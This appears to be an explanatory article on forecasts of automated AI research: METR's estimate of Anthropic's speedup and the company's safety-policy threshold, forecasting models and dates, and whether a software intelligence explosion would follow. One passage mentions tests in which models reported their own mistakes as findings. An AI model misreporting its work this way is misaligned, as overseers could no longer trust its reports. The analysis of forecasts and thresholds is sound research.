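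Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made Anthropic's researchers faster but concludes that it accounts for less than half of the company's acceleration. Tadepalli argues that faster researchers need more chips to test their ideas, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to increase its research compute (separate from the compute used to train its main models) in proportion. In Greenblatt's formula, if labour and research compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth in pace and compute for 45%. Multiplying that 55% by METR's 80% gives AI a 44% share, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion.

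Part of this dispute is about what to count as an effect of AI. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers faster, one could fairly count the chips as an indirect effect. The distinction between compute and AI use matters more for policy, because a government can restrict research compute more easily than it can restrict researchers' use of AI. Tadepalli thinks the result favours restricting research compute.

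### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If METR is roughly right, Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. The simple formula treats all progress as the result of research and leaves out growth in training computation, which AI assistance does not directly speed up.

In Anthropic's example, algorithms and training computation each account for half of normal progress, so algorithmic progress has to triple for overall progress to double, because (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. By the square-root rule, tripling it takes nine times the labour. The table below compares this with the simpler calculation, with experiment compute fixed in both.

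| Overall pace | Labour needed if all progress comes from algorithms | Labour needed if half does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.9 times | 5.8 times |
| 1.9 times | 3.6 times | 7.8 times |
| 2 times | 4 times | 9 times |

Cotra reasons in the same way, but allows for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it. Algorithmic progress would then have to be two to three times as fast, which would take four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times the labour to account for the easy ideas Anthropic has already used up.

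Cotra compares a tenfold increase in labour to researchers doing everything, including thinking and reading, ten times as fast, so that they live through ten days for each day that passes outside. Having ten times as many people would not be equivalent, because people on a team hinder each other and ten of them rarely produce ten times as much as one. Anthropic probably could not have achieved a tenfold increase by hiring any number of people.

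Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. Their reports are weak support, though, because people often overestimate such gains. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the acceleration and that experiment compute grew no faster than before. If nostalgebraist is right to question the first assumption, or Tadepalli the second, the necessary uplift is much smaller.

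### The argument over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger precautions once automation has substantially helped to double the pace of progress, so the difference between a 1.9-fold and a twofold speedup could affect what the company has to do.

In February 2026 Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) replied in May that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. A security blogger points out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that in its next risk report, in August, the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, because the models had saturated its best tests.

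In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was a factor of just under two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

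METR thought the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, but it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Its view on the threshold therefore concerns only whether a warning was due. Anthropic moved closer to this view in its November stock-market filing. Cotra, who goes further and thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold, works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts.

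The measurements cannot settle this, because METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and the threshold is well inside it. The baseline is also debatable, since the policy uses the fastest earlier progress and METR's earlier period might have been unusually slow. Tadepalli's lower figure for AI's share, 44%, would not necessarily keep Anthropic below the threshold, because it could still be a substantial part of the doubling.

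Cotra's reading seems more sensible for a threshold meant to give early warning. Anthropic's private estimate was close to two in August, and later evidence raised it. A company that waited until the whole interval was above two might wait through several more models, each of which could speed up the development of the next.

### What OpenAI's data add

Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI's November figures count against METR's conclusion. If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, OpenAI should see a similar speedup, because its models are close behind and its researchers also use agents heavily. Researchers' use of coding tools and tokens at OpenAI had risen by about 900% since July, and lines of code per contributor had followed a similar trend. But the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

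A researcher who writes eight times as much code but runs hardly any more experiments may not be discovering much more. The figures fit a company whose researchers have plenty of help with code but too few chips to test everything they write. But counting experiments misses improvements in their quality. Agents could speed up progress without changing the count by helping researchers drop bad ideas earlier or learn more from a single large run.

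The progress of OpenAI's models is a better test of the competing explanations than the company's experiment counts. Reasoning training already made those models improve faster in 2024. If the same kind of training explains Anthropic's acceleration, there is no obvious reason for OpenAI's progress to speed up again. If AI assistance explains it, OpenAI's progress should soon speed up a second time, unless a shortage of chips prevents it.

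## How forecasters arrive at dates

Most forecasts of automated AI research begin by extrapolating a quantity that has grown steadily, such as the time horizon. The forecaster estimates how fast it is growing and what level it must reach for a milestone such as the Automated Coder (AC). Past data give some idea of the growth rate, but the required level is a guess because nobody has seen an AC yet. More elaborate models add a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves it.

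### Extrapolating the time horizon

In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic used time horizons to forecast when the superhuman coder of *AI 2027* would arrive. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and estimated that the horizon would double every 4.5 months. Jurkovic's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was a month and a half of human work. Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

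They were also unsure about the shape of the trend. Growth is exponential if every doubling takes the same time, and superexponential if the doublings get shorter. Lifland gave each a 45% probability, and modelled superexponential growth by making each doubling 10% shorter than the one before.

Ten years of work, at 2,000 hours a year, is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, so the horizon has to double 16.3 times. At 4.5 months each, the doublings take 73 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) / 0.1, or 37 months. The dates below are measured from March 2025 and leave out Lifland and Jurkovic's adjustments for cost, speed and AI's help with research.

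| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Date if doublings take equal time | Date if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (250 hours) | 10 | Late 2028 | Summer 2027 |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |

The choice of required horizon moves the date by more than two years if every doubling takes the same amount of time, but by about eight months if each doubling takes less time than the last. In the second case, all the doublings together take at most 45 months, so even an infinite horizon would arrive by the end of 2028.

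The AI Futures Project argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite. Cotra gives a more practical reason for taking infinite horizons seriously in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). A one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a team can split a year-long project into pieces that take a few weeks each. Agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents acting as managers. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

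The data do not show whether horizons are growing exponentially or superexponentially. Growth has been faster since 2024, which fits a superexponential trend, but in December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned against that interpretation because other benchmarks had sped up too and companies had been scaling up reinforcement learning at a pace they could not sustain. With his other settings unchanged, switching to a purely exponential trend delayed AC by five years, to 2034. An exponential trend with the faster doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

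The AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's main forecasting tool, has a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling of time horizon is than the one before. In a METR note, Thomas Kwa found that changing this parameter could move the forecast date for an Automated Coder (AC) from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the parameter's value.

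The required level can also change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April 2026 that Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon required for AC from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time of four months (previously 5.5).

An agent's horizon also depends on the kind of task, which complicates forecasting. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify than on METR's tasks, and a half to a third as long on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. Horizons on the easy-to-verify tasks are therefore 40 to 60 times longer than on the internal ones. If horizons double every four months, they take nearly two years to grow that much.

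### Extrapolating uplift

Since August 2026, Lifland and colleagues have given most weight to coding uplift. In this method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so subtracting 1 leaves only the gain from AI.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a five-month doubling time for the gain, and an uplift of 20 at AC.

1. The gain in August 2026 is 2 − 1 = 1.
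2. The gain at AC is 20 − 1 = 19.
3. Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings.
4. At five months each, they take 4.25 × 5 = 21 months.
5. Twenty-one months after August 2026 is May 2028.

The next table changes one estimate at a time, using alternatives that Lifland and colleagues discuss: a lower bound of 1.04 from METR's second trial, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, a faster doubling time based on Anthropic's surveys, and the full AI Futures Model's uplift of 32 at AC.

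| Estimate changed | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Uplift in August 2026 is 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift in August 2026 is 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| Uplift at AC is 32 | 4.95 | September 2028 |

The method's main attraction is that the forecast date depends little on the uplift required. Raising that requirement from 20 to 32 delays AC by less than four months, whereas Kokotajlo's and Lifland's required time horizons, one year and 125 years, are seven doublings apart. The method's weakness is that nobody has measured the current uplift well.

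The growth rate is also shaky. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later, so the gain (uplift minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend. The two surveys are also not very comparable because, according to the AI Futures Project, the 1.25 is a median for people chosen as heavy users of Claude Code, while the 4 is a geometric mean.

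Lifland and colleagues reply that exaggeration wouldn't affect the growth rate much unless it had increased over time. That holds if people exaggerate the gain by a constant factor. But if they overstated the whole uplift by a quarter both times, the true uplifts would be 1 and 3.2. An uplift of 1 means no gain, and growth from zero has no doubling time. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both thought the gain was growing more slowly.

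A reader of the project's blog raised a more basic objection: a large speed-up for human coders does not show that AI can work without them, since multiplying zero by any number still gives zero. The full model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do so. In the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105% by default, so it passes 100% at some finite level of ability. METR's note calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. If a few tasks turn out to be much harder than the rest, uplift could pass 20 well before a company would give up its engineers.

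Revenue provides a third way to forecast when an AC will arrive. The leading company's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising by about 15 points a year in August. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate this relationship to the revenue they think a company with an AC would earn. They expect revenue growth to slow, and use a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

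Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave much the same date. The agreement is only modest evidence, because one person guessed the inputs to all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased them.

### Letting automation speed up progress

Extrapolation alone leaves out the way better AI speeds up further AI development, which may be the most important effect. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 to replace the simpler model behind *AI 2027*, is meant to include this effect. The model divides AI progress into three stages.

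1. **Automating coding.** The model projects how computing, human labour and AI assistance raise effective compute until it reaches the level needed for AC. Time horizon, uplift or revenue sets that level.
2. **Automating research taste.** After AC, progress depends on how far faster coding speeds up research before experiments run short of chips, how good the AI's research taste already is, and how quickly it improves. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).
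3. **Improvement after full automation.** AI systems without human researchers continue to improve AI, either faster and faster or with diminishing gains.

The model has 33 parameters. Data support some of them, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Each forecaster therefore gives ranges instead of single values, and the model runs many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. The median is the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone. Forecasters then adjust the result by hand. Lifland usually moves it later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. In August, Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60%.

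METR's simpler model of February 2026 has eight parameters and took Kwa about 15 hours to build and write up. It drops time horizons and research taste, and follows the share of AI research that AI has automated:

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

S′ = R × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v × ln(C × S / E)))

- R is research output, L is human labour and C is compute.
- S is the efficiency of the software, and S′ is how fast it is rising, so C × S is effective compute.
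- f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and E is the effective compute at which that share is half.
- α and ζ are the weights of labour and compute.
- β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better.
- v measures how quickly extra ability turns into automation.

The feedback loop works through f. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating half of the tasks doubles the labour on each remaining one. That raises research output, which makes the software more efficient and automates more tasks. Labour's fairly low weight slows the loop. With α at 0.25, a hundredfold increase in effective labour only triples research output. The loop also slows because improvements get harder to find. Each time efficiency doubles, research output has to rise by a factor of 2^β, between about 1.2 and 2, to keep the software improving at the same rate.

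A rough calculation shows where the date comes from. Going from 50% to 99% automation means multiplying effective compute by e^(4.6/v). The range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, and its midpoint gives an increase of about 490,000-fold. In January 2026 Kwa put growth at fivefold a year for efficiency and 2.6-fold for compute, or 13-fold combined. At that rate, reaching 99% takes 5.1 years from 50% automation and 6.3 years from 25%, the two ends of Kwa's range for the starting share. Constant growth would therefore reach 99% in 2031 or 2032.

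The simulations, which let growth speed up and slow down, give a median of 2032. Kwa made deliberately conservative assumptions: time horizons do not grow superexponentially, the last few tasks are never automated, and extra automated work cannot make up for what people still do slowly. The model is therefore most useful for showing how much can be predicted without the AI Futures Model's bolder assumptions. Kwa thinks any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That prediction also depends on guesses, and Kwa could not test the model on earlier years because AI had automated very little research before 2025.

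### Treating a scenario as a timetable

*AI 2027* also provides a way to forecast that needs no estimate of the required level. It contains dated predictions about benchmarks, revenue, computing and other measures. If reality has been moving at a constant fraction of the scenario's speed, later events should be late in proportion:

date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) / pace

The scenario came out in April 2025 (2025.25), and the AI Futures Project uses the start of 2027, 1.75 years later, as its date for AC. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AC arrives at 2025.25 + 1.75 / 0.75 = 2027.6, or about August 2027. The August 2026 review estimated the pace at roughly 70 to 90%, which gives dates from March to October 2027. Kokotajlo also considered 60%, which gives early 2028.

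The measured pace depends on how one averages the predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) put it at about 65% by averaging categories of prediction and 75% by averaging individual predictions. Some predictions have little to do with capabilities, including the one with the largest error in the August review, which was about how much public attention AI would receive. One of the forecasters later suggested that they should perhaps have left it out. The method also assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order, which becomes more doubtful the further one extends it.

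### The November revision

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast dates earlier in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. They calculated that AI had raised the pace of progress at the company to about 1.7 times the old rate, which put this measure five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, most other measures had been behind the scenario.

They tried several ways of turning this into a date for SAR. Extending recent progress in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads gave late 2027. Extending the rise in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index gave July or December 2027, depending on when the speed-up began. Self-reported uplift gave mid-2028.

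They also ran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for SAR in those simulations was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the median date was later, because this excluded many of the simulations in which the speed-up was growing fastest.

All of the forecasters now expect SAR in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. Their forecasts are not fully independent, because nearly all of them rely on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic. The February date is the least convincing, because its median run assumes that AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 could choose experiments as well as a median researcher when the goal was fixed, but leading models did little better than chance when they judged research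 proposals.

Others shifted their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028. He warns that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can change the date dramatically. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration between 1.3 and 3. Cotra writes that the naive extrapolation, in which acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year.

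### Dated forecasts and what they are about

The forecasts below are medians unless labeled otherwise in the table. FutureSearch's figure combines the estimates of three professional forecasters. The August dates come from Lifland and colleagues. Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

| Made | Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
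| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Superhuman coder | Early 2027 (scenario, not a median) |
| April 2025 | Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| April 2025 | FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | 2033 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AC | Late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | AC | 2032 |
| December 2025 | Metaculus and Manifold, combined | Artificial general intelligence | 2030 |
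| February 2026 | METR | 99% automation of AI R&D | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | Mid-2030 |
| 2026 | Greenblatt | Full automation of AI R&D | About 2030 or 2031 |
| 2026 | Cotra | AI research parity | Early 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | AC | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | AC | January 2030 |
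| September 2026 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (company goal) |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | SAR | Likely in 2027 |

The date in the first row comes from a story about one plausible future, and Lifland's median was already three years later when the story came out. People who treat 2027 as the original forecast therefore exaggerate how far the forecasters moved their dates in 2025. OpenAI's date is a target the company set for itself, with no stated probability of success.

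The combined figure from Metaculus and Manifold, another public forecasting site, predates METR's assessment. It is for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost anything people can. Such forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, AI academics' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation.

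### The forecasters' record

None of the milestones in the table has clearly arrived, so nobody can yet grade those forecasts directly. Forecasters also estimated the underlying trends, which can be checked, and most expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. That soon looked too low, and in February Cotra published a revised guess of more than 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of 40 hours is at the top of Cotra's original 60% range (15 to 40 hours) but well short of the revised guess. Going from 40 to 100 hours takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the reported rate. Cotra may therefore have overcorrected, although a newer model could still have a longer horizon.

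The same bias appears across a much wider group. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, were among the furthest off. Most people on one forecasting panel expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies had $100 billion by July.

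Todd's own early forecasts were also too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a rate about halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was reasonable at the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in August that the year's doubling time was about 135 days, compared with 210 historically, but saw none of the very large jumps that some people had predicted. In December, Kokotajlo still thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. By November 2026, the reported doubling time was about 110 days.

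Company leaders were the main group to err on the optimistic side, though by Todd's account only slightly. Events they expected in six months typically took six to 18. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will soon provide a harder test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why its author thought that prediction was unlikely to come true.

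*AI 2027* was more accurate than most forecasts. Overall progress ran at 70 to 90% of the pace it predicted, but revenue grew faster than it predicted. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The AI Futures Model has had a more serious failure. In August 2026, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Less than three months later, the forecasters themselves interpreted METR's report as showing a speedup of that size. They looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

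With Lifland's estimates as inputs, the December 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder about five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. About two of those years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated. Part of that change fixed a bug. If AI was speeding up progress 1.1-fold and a superhuman coder would speed it up 8.5-fold, the old code calculated a 3.1-fold speedup at the halfway point, when the forecasters had intended 1.9-fold. But the correction may have gone too far, since METR's result surprised them about early automation.

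The model may also have been closer to the truth than the new estimate. It gave the measured result a probability of less than 4%, which is a reason to doubt both the model and the measurement. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but largely on the basis of redacted evidence. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, the result is much less surprising, and the case for moving SAR into 2027 is much weaker.

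Kokotajlo's median for AC moved about two years earlier between December 2025 and August 2026, and earlier again in the November revision. A good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict, so three in a row towards earlier dates suggest that he had been responding too slowly to the evidence. But three revisions are only weak evidence of this, and the large revision just before them moved the median later.

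Forecasters who underestimated benchmarks and revenue have not necessarily misjudged the time to AC or SAR. Fast growth implies an earlier date for a milestone only if the forecaster has correctly guessed the level it requires, and this record does not test those guesses. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, even though they underestimated the technology.

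### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Many of these dates are conditional. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown, no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, and no significant disruption to supply chains. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. Before that, its documentation implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, while some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. Its revisions over 2026 are therefore not perfectly comparable.

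A forecaster's median date can depend on whether the forecast assumes that nobody slows AI down. Suppose a forecaster gives AC a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 under that assumption, but sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it from arriving by then. The overall chance is 0.75 × 60% = 45%, so the median moves from before the end of 2028 to after it, even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

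A company planning its hiring needs the unconditional forecast, but a government deciding whether to intervene needs the conditional one, because a forecast that already assumed intervention would make the problem look less urgent. Lifland and colleagues forecast the conditional date because they think it is more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

The condition also makes the forecasts harder to grade. If companies pause for several months and 2027 ends without a SAR, the forecasters can reasonably say that their condition was not met, and critics that a SAR would not have arrived even without the pause. The November update itself calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments and companies followed that advice, the forecast of a SAR in 2027 could not be tested.

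## Whether automated AI research would keep accelerating

Most forecasts of automated AI research stop at the point where AI can do the whole job. After that, AI systems could keep accelerating progress, or they could speed it up once and then run short of ideas, chips or time. Continued acceleration that comes from AI improving its own software, without more hardware, is called a software intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good described the basic loop in 1965, in which a machine cleverer than any person could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

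Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, turned this idea into an argument that one can compare with data. It rests on four premises:

1. AI can do all the work of improving AI software.
2. Better software gives a company more AI researchers, or better ones, on the same chips.
3. The research workforce grows faster than further improvements get harder to find.
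4. Experiments and training runs do not hold the researchers back.

Eth and Davidson reluctantly estimate a 30 to 60% chance of an explosion if the first premise holds, hardware stays fixed and people do not deliberately slow development.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) updated the argument. It concludes that an explosion is possible, but calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also among them, so the paper is not an independent check on their earlier work.

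### Doing all of the research

Der Spiegel (2026) quotes a sceptic, Yang, who denies that today's models meet the first premise. According to Yang, a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the smaller tasks itself, but people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. Yang adds that AI is poor at evaluating its own results, so developers have to check its code. That fits the tests in which models reported their own mistakes as findings, but the objection concerns current systems and may not apply to later ones.

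Others doubt that AI-assisted research is anything new. CSET notes that some observers compare it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to spreadsheets. Technologies have helped improve themselves before without leading to explosive progress. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design software. Chan and colleagues reply that AI could take over a growing share of the research itself, so each advance would speed up more of the work that leads to the next one. Chip-design software, by contrast, speeds up only part of an engineer's job, however good the chips get.

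Under Amdahl's law, the share of the work that AI cannot do limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI does 95% of the work, progress can be at most 20 times as fast, however good the AI gets at its part. For the acceleration to continue, the human share has to keep shrinking.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model in which better software has two effects. It lets a company run more AI researchers on each chip, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If each doubling of software halved the human share, one doubling would cut a 5% share to 2.5% and raise the limit from 20 to 40 times the original pace. Running more copies of the same AI would not raise the limit, because none of them could do the tasks that still need people.

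Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. They have no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow research.

### From better software to more researchers

A leading AI company employs thousands of researchers, and Chan and colleagues estimate that it could run enough AI to match millions. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In tests on research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way.

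That estimate counts all the computing OpenAI has for running models, leaving none for its customers. It also assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson consider a less favourable case, in which the first such systems need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

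Even so, the workforce would probably not stay that small for long. Chan and colleagues report that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because hardware got cheaper. If software alone kept up those rates, the number of automated researchers would take between eight months and just over two years to grow 100-fold. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

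If better software halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, a company can run twice as many copies. Halving the compute needed for training lets the company train a better model instead, and nobody knows how many extra copies that is worth. It may be worth more than it counts for in the simple forecasting models, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

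Progress from automated AI research may also be worth less if it is narrow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow abilities, such as optimising code against a score, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI might get much better at some kinds of optimisation without getting better at the rest of AI research, in which case the feedback loop of AI improving AI would stall. Or it might get much better at AI research without improving as fast at other work. Tadepalli's doubts about superintelligence in 2027 are of this second kind, so they concern how much an intelligence explosion would achieve more than whether one could start.

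### When doublings get shorter

Even with a fast-growing workforce, progress could slow because researchers find the easy improvements first. Economists have found that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed many more researchers over time to keep up the same rate of progress. People who reject the third premise usually give this reason.

Eth and Davidson use a toy model to weigh the two effects against each other. The model starts with one AI researcher, and each researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take three papers and then 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over one month. Improvements get harder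 to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes fewer than twice as many papers as the one before.

Outside the toy model, the returns to software research, r, describe this balance. r is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, r determines how long each doubling takes.

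1. Doubling the software once takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, so cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before.
3. The workforce is twice as large as it was for the previous doubling, so it does any given amount of work in half the time.
4. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before.

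length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous one = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1, each doubling takes as long as the last, so growth stays exponential. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and at r = 0.7 it takes 1.35 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month, which is Eth and Davidson's illustrative figure for the moment when AI takes over all the research.

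| r | Length relative to previous doubling | Length of fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 100 days | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 30 days | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 days | 6 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 8 days | 3.4 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 5 days | 2.7 months |

Early on, an observer would have trouble telling whether progress was accelerating or slowing. Three doublings take 2.7 months at r = 1.2 and 4.2 months at r = 0.7, and measurements of AI progress are rarely precise enough to distinguish the two.

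A fizzle, in which r is below 1, could still bring very rapid change in the first year. At r = 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in that year, which Eth and Davidson think is roughly comparable to a year of recent progress from software and hardware combined. In their more extreme case, r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. AI would then make about five years' progress in the first year, 1.5 years' in the second and one year's in the third.

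### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates any research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast cumulative human research effort has grown. If the efficiency of a type of software doubled twice while cumulative research effort doubled once, r was 2. Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
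|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles of a standard form | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson gave image recognition the most weight, because it uses the same kind of AI as language models. The 90% interval for the image recognition estimate runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The last figure in the table, 4, is the roughest. It comes from dividing the typical family of algorithms' 28% annual efficiency gain by the growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, which was about 7% a year.

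These figures also show that ideas can get harder to find while r stays above 1. Davidson had earlier estimated r for computer hardware at about 7, even though chipmakers needed ever more researchers. That estimate is probably too high, because it includes gains that came from practice and larger factories rather than research.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates by judgement. The estimates measure efficiency gains, so they largely leave out better use of trained models and entirely new abilities, each of which might double r. Allowing for these gave a range of 1 to 4. But researchers made this progress while computing was growing fast, and they may have been picking the easy improvements at each new scale. Eth and Davidson therefore cut the range to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, which makes it quite plausible that progress would fizzle out.

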